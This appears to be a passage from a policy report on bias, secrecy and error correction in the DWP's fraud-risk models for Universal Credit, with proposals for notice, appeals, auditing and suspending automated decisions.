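DWP's model for Universal Credit advances, which is still in use, shows how these duties work in practice. It sends high-risk requests to staff before payment. The model has had more than one fairness analysis, and the Public Law Project, a legal charity, obtained an early one through a freedom of information request. Computer Weekly's *DWP ‘fairness analysis’ reveals bias in AI fraud detection system* reports that the analysis found statistically significant disparities by age, disability, marital status and nationality. The department said it had "no immediate concerns of unfair treatment".

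Parliament's Public Accounts Committee concluded that DWP had not done enough to understand the effects of machine learning, and the department promised to publish its analysis of bias, according to Public Law Project's *DWP needs to assess bias in its automated systems says committee*. DWP published a fairness assessment in July 2025. According to Civil Service World's *What is the cost of DWP’s UC anti-fraud algorithm?*, DWP acknowledged in the assessment that the model was more likely to refer non-UK nationals than UK nationals. The assessment also covered how often staff refused the advance after a referral.

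Those refusals are relevant, but they can't show that the model treats honest people equally. In Amsterdam, flags were more often correct for non-Dutch applicants than for Dutch ones, yet a non-Dutch applicant with a sound application was much more likely to be flagged than a Dutch one.

To judge whether the advances model was a reasonable and proportionate control, DWP weighed the statistics against the size of the fraud problem, the safeguards and the delay to claimants. The size of the problem is, on its own, weak evidence that a control is proportionate. In the SyRI case, the judges accepted that fraud was serious and still found the safeguards inadequate. Whether the advances model is proportionate depends on how much fraud it prevents beyond what other checks would have caught, and how many honest people it delays to do so.

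The Independent Monitoring Authority (IMA, 2026), a public watchdog that protects the rights of EU citizens living in Britain under the Brexit agreements, has since looked more closely at the model. DWP showed it classified information, including during a site visit, and the IMA was satisfied that the model doesn't use nationality or anything similar as a risk factor. This is compatible with the higher referral rate for non-UK nationals, because other risk factors can be more common among them. The finding rules out one cause of the disparity but doesn't show that the disparity is justified.

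In October 2026, an MP asked DWP how many claims AI had referred for investigation each year since 2023, how many of those referrals were upheld, and what the rates were for each protected group. In an answer published by UK Parliament, the department said that AI does not refer claims directly for fraud investigation, and it gave none of the figures. A more precise question would be how many advance requests the model sent to staff, how many of those requests staff approved, and how long the approved claimants waited, broken down by protected group.

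The following month, IBTimes UK reported that DWP was testing a model that helps select existing Universal Credit claims for review. This model could matter more than the advances model because a review can affect a payment that someone already lives on. Beyond the Vote puts the savings from Targeted Case Review at £581 million from 1.15 million reviews since August 2022, or about £500 per review. Those savings are a good reason to choose claims carefully, but also a reason for the department to carry out many more reviews.

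An average saving doesn't show how a review affects someone whose claim is in order. Disability News Service's *DWP destroyed my life, says disabled woman repeatedly forced through universal credit* (2026) reports on a claimant whom DWP reviewed repeatedly, although it knew about her history of suicidal thoughts. Reviews can do this kind of harm whether software or staff select the claims. But a model could make repeated reviews more likely, because a claim whose details haven't changed may keep getting the same high score. DWP could reduce the risk by excluding people from further reviews for a set period after a review finds nothing wrong, and by letting staff exempt people whom a review might endanger.

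### What outsiders can and cannot check

DWP publishes a transparency record, so outsiders can learn that the advances model exists, what it is for and which part of the department runs it. They can also read the fairness assessment, see that referral rates differ, and compare ministers' answers with both documents.

They can't check the IMA's assurance about nationality, since the evidence is classified, and they can't test the model on made-up claims to see which details raise the score. *Secretive DWP Welfare Algorithms Put Millions’ Rights at Risk*, by the civil liberties group Big Brother Watch, reports that the department went to court to keep details of the model's data risks secret. The group also obtained analyses of several models in the pilot stage and found disparities by age, nationality, relationship status and reported illness. It campaigns against such systems, so its conclusions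 deserve some caution, but the analyses came from the department.

DWP has a fair reason for some of this secrecy, because organised fraudsters could adjust their claims if it published the exact features and weights. But publishing how many honest people the model delays, or whether it delays disabled people more often, wouldn't help anyone commit fraud. The department could probably estimate these figures, because it already sends a control group of requests to staff along with the ones the model flags. Independent auditors could examine the weights in private and publish their conclusions, along with any questions they couldn't answer.

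### What a workable challenge needs

People can't dispute the use of a risk score if they don't know it exists. DWP's staff don't know which requests the model referred. This may stop them from treating those claimants as suspects, but it also means they can't tell the claimants about the referral. The department could solve this by sending an automatic letter after staff decide. Notice also has to reach people who don't use the internet, and it should arrive before a payment stops whenever possible.

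The person then needs reasons they can answer. "Your application did not meet the criteria" gives them nothing to correct, but "Your bank reported a deposit of R700 on 3 May, and we counted it as income" lets them explain that the money was for a school uniform. The agency can disclose a fact like this about the person's own case without exposing the whole model. If the agency can't name the facts behind a refusal, it shouldn't refuse the claim.

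An appeal must go to someone who can look at new evidence and change the decision. It needs a deadline and a way to apply by phone or in person. The agency should normally keep paying an existing claimant until the appeal is over, because a claimant who wins after three months may already have lost their home. People need this protection even though telling participants about an appeal made no significant difference to support for AI in Dong and colleagues' experiment.

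Appeals are a poor way to measure errors, however. *Due Process on Hold* cites the legal scholar Jerry Mashaw's argument that they reveal only a small fraction of an agency's mistakes. Suppose the invented office uses the AI process and wrongly refuses 150 of its 1,000 applicants. If 40 appeal and 30 win, 120 people are still wrongly denied the benefit, and the office can report that it reversed only 3% of its decisions, although 15% were wrong.

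The agency therefore needs to recheck a random sample of decisions, including refusals that nobody appealed and claims that the system never flagged. It should publish the rates of false rejections and wrongful flags for each group, along with the number of cases behind each rate and the delay to honest claimants. It should report errors by software and by staff separately, so that readers can see whether human review corrects the model's mistakes or just approves them. It may need to combine very small groups to protect privacy.

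Publishing an error rate doesn't oblige anyone to act on it. In the Robodebt scheme, tribunal members could cancel one person's debt but couldn't stop the department from using the same method on the next person. Someone has to be able to suspend the whole system, as an elected official did in Amsterdam, and that person shouldn't need the system's savings to meet a target. The agency should also decide in advance what would trigger a suspension, such as the system having a higher false rejection rate than staff, or a tribunal ruling that the method is unlawful.

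Suspending the AI can also harm claimants if it stops their payments. The hypothetical office could instead switch off automatic refusals and let the AI continue to approve claims. This works only if there are enough caseworkers to decide the remaining claims, so the office should retain them and practise the switch in advance.
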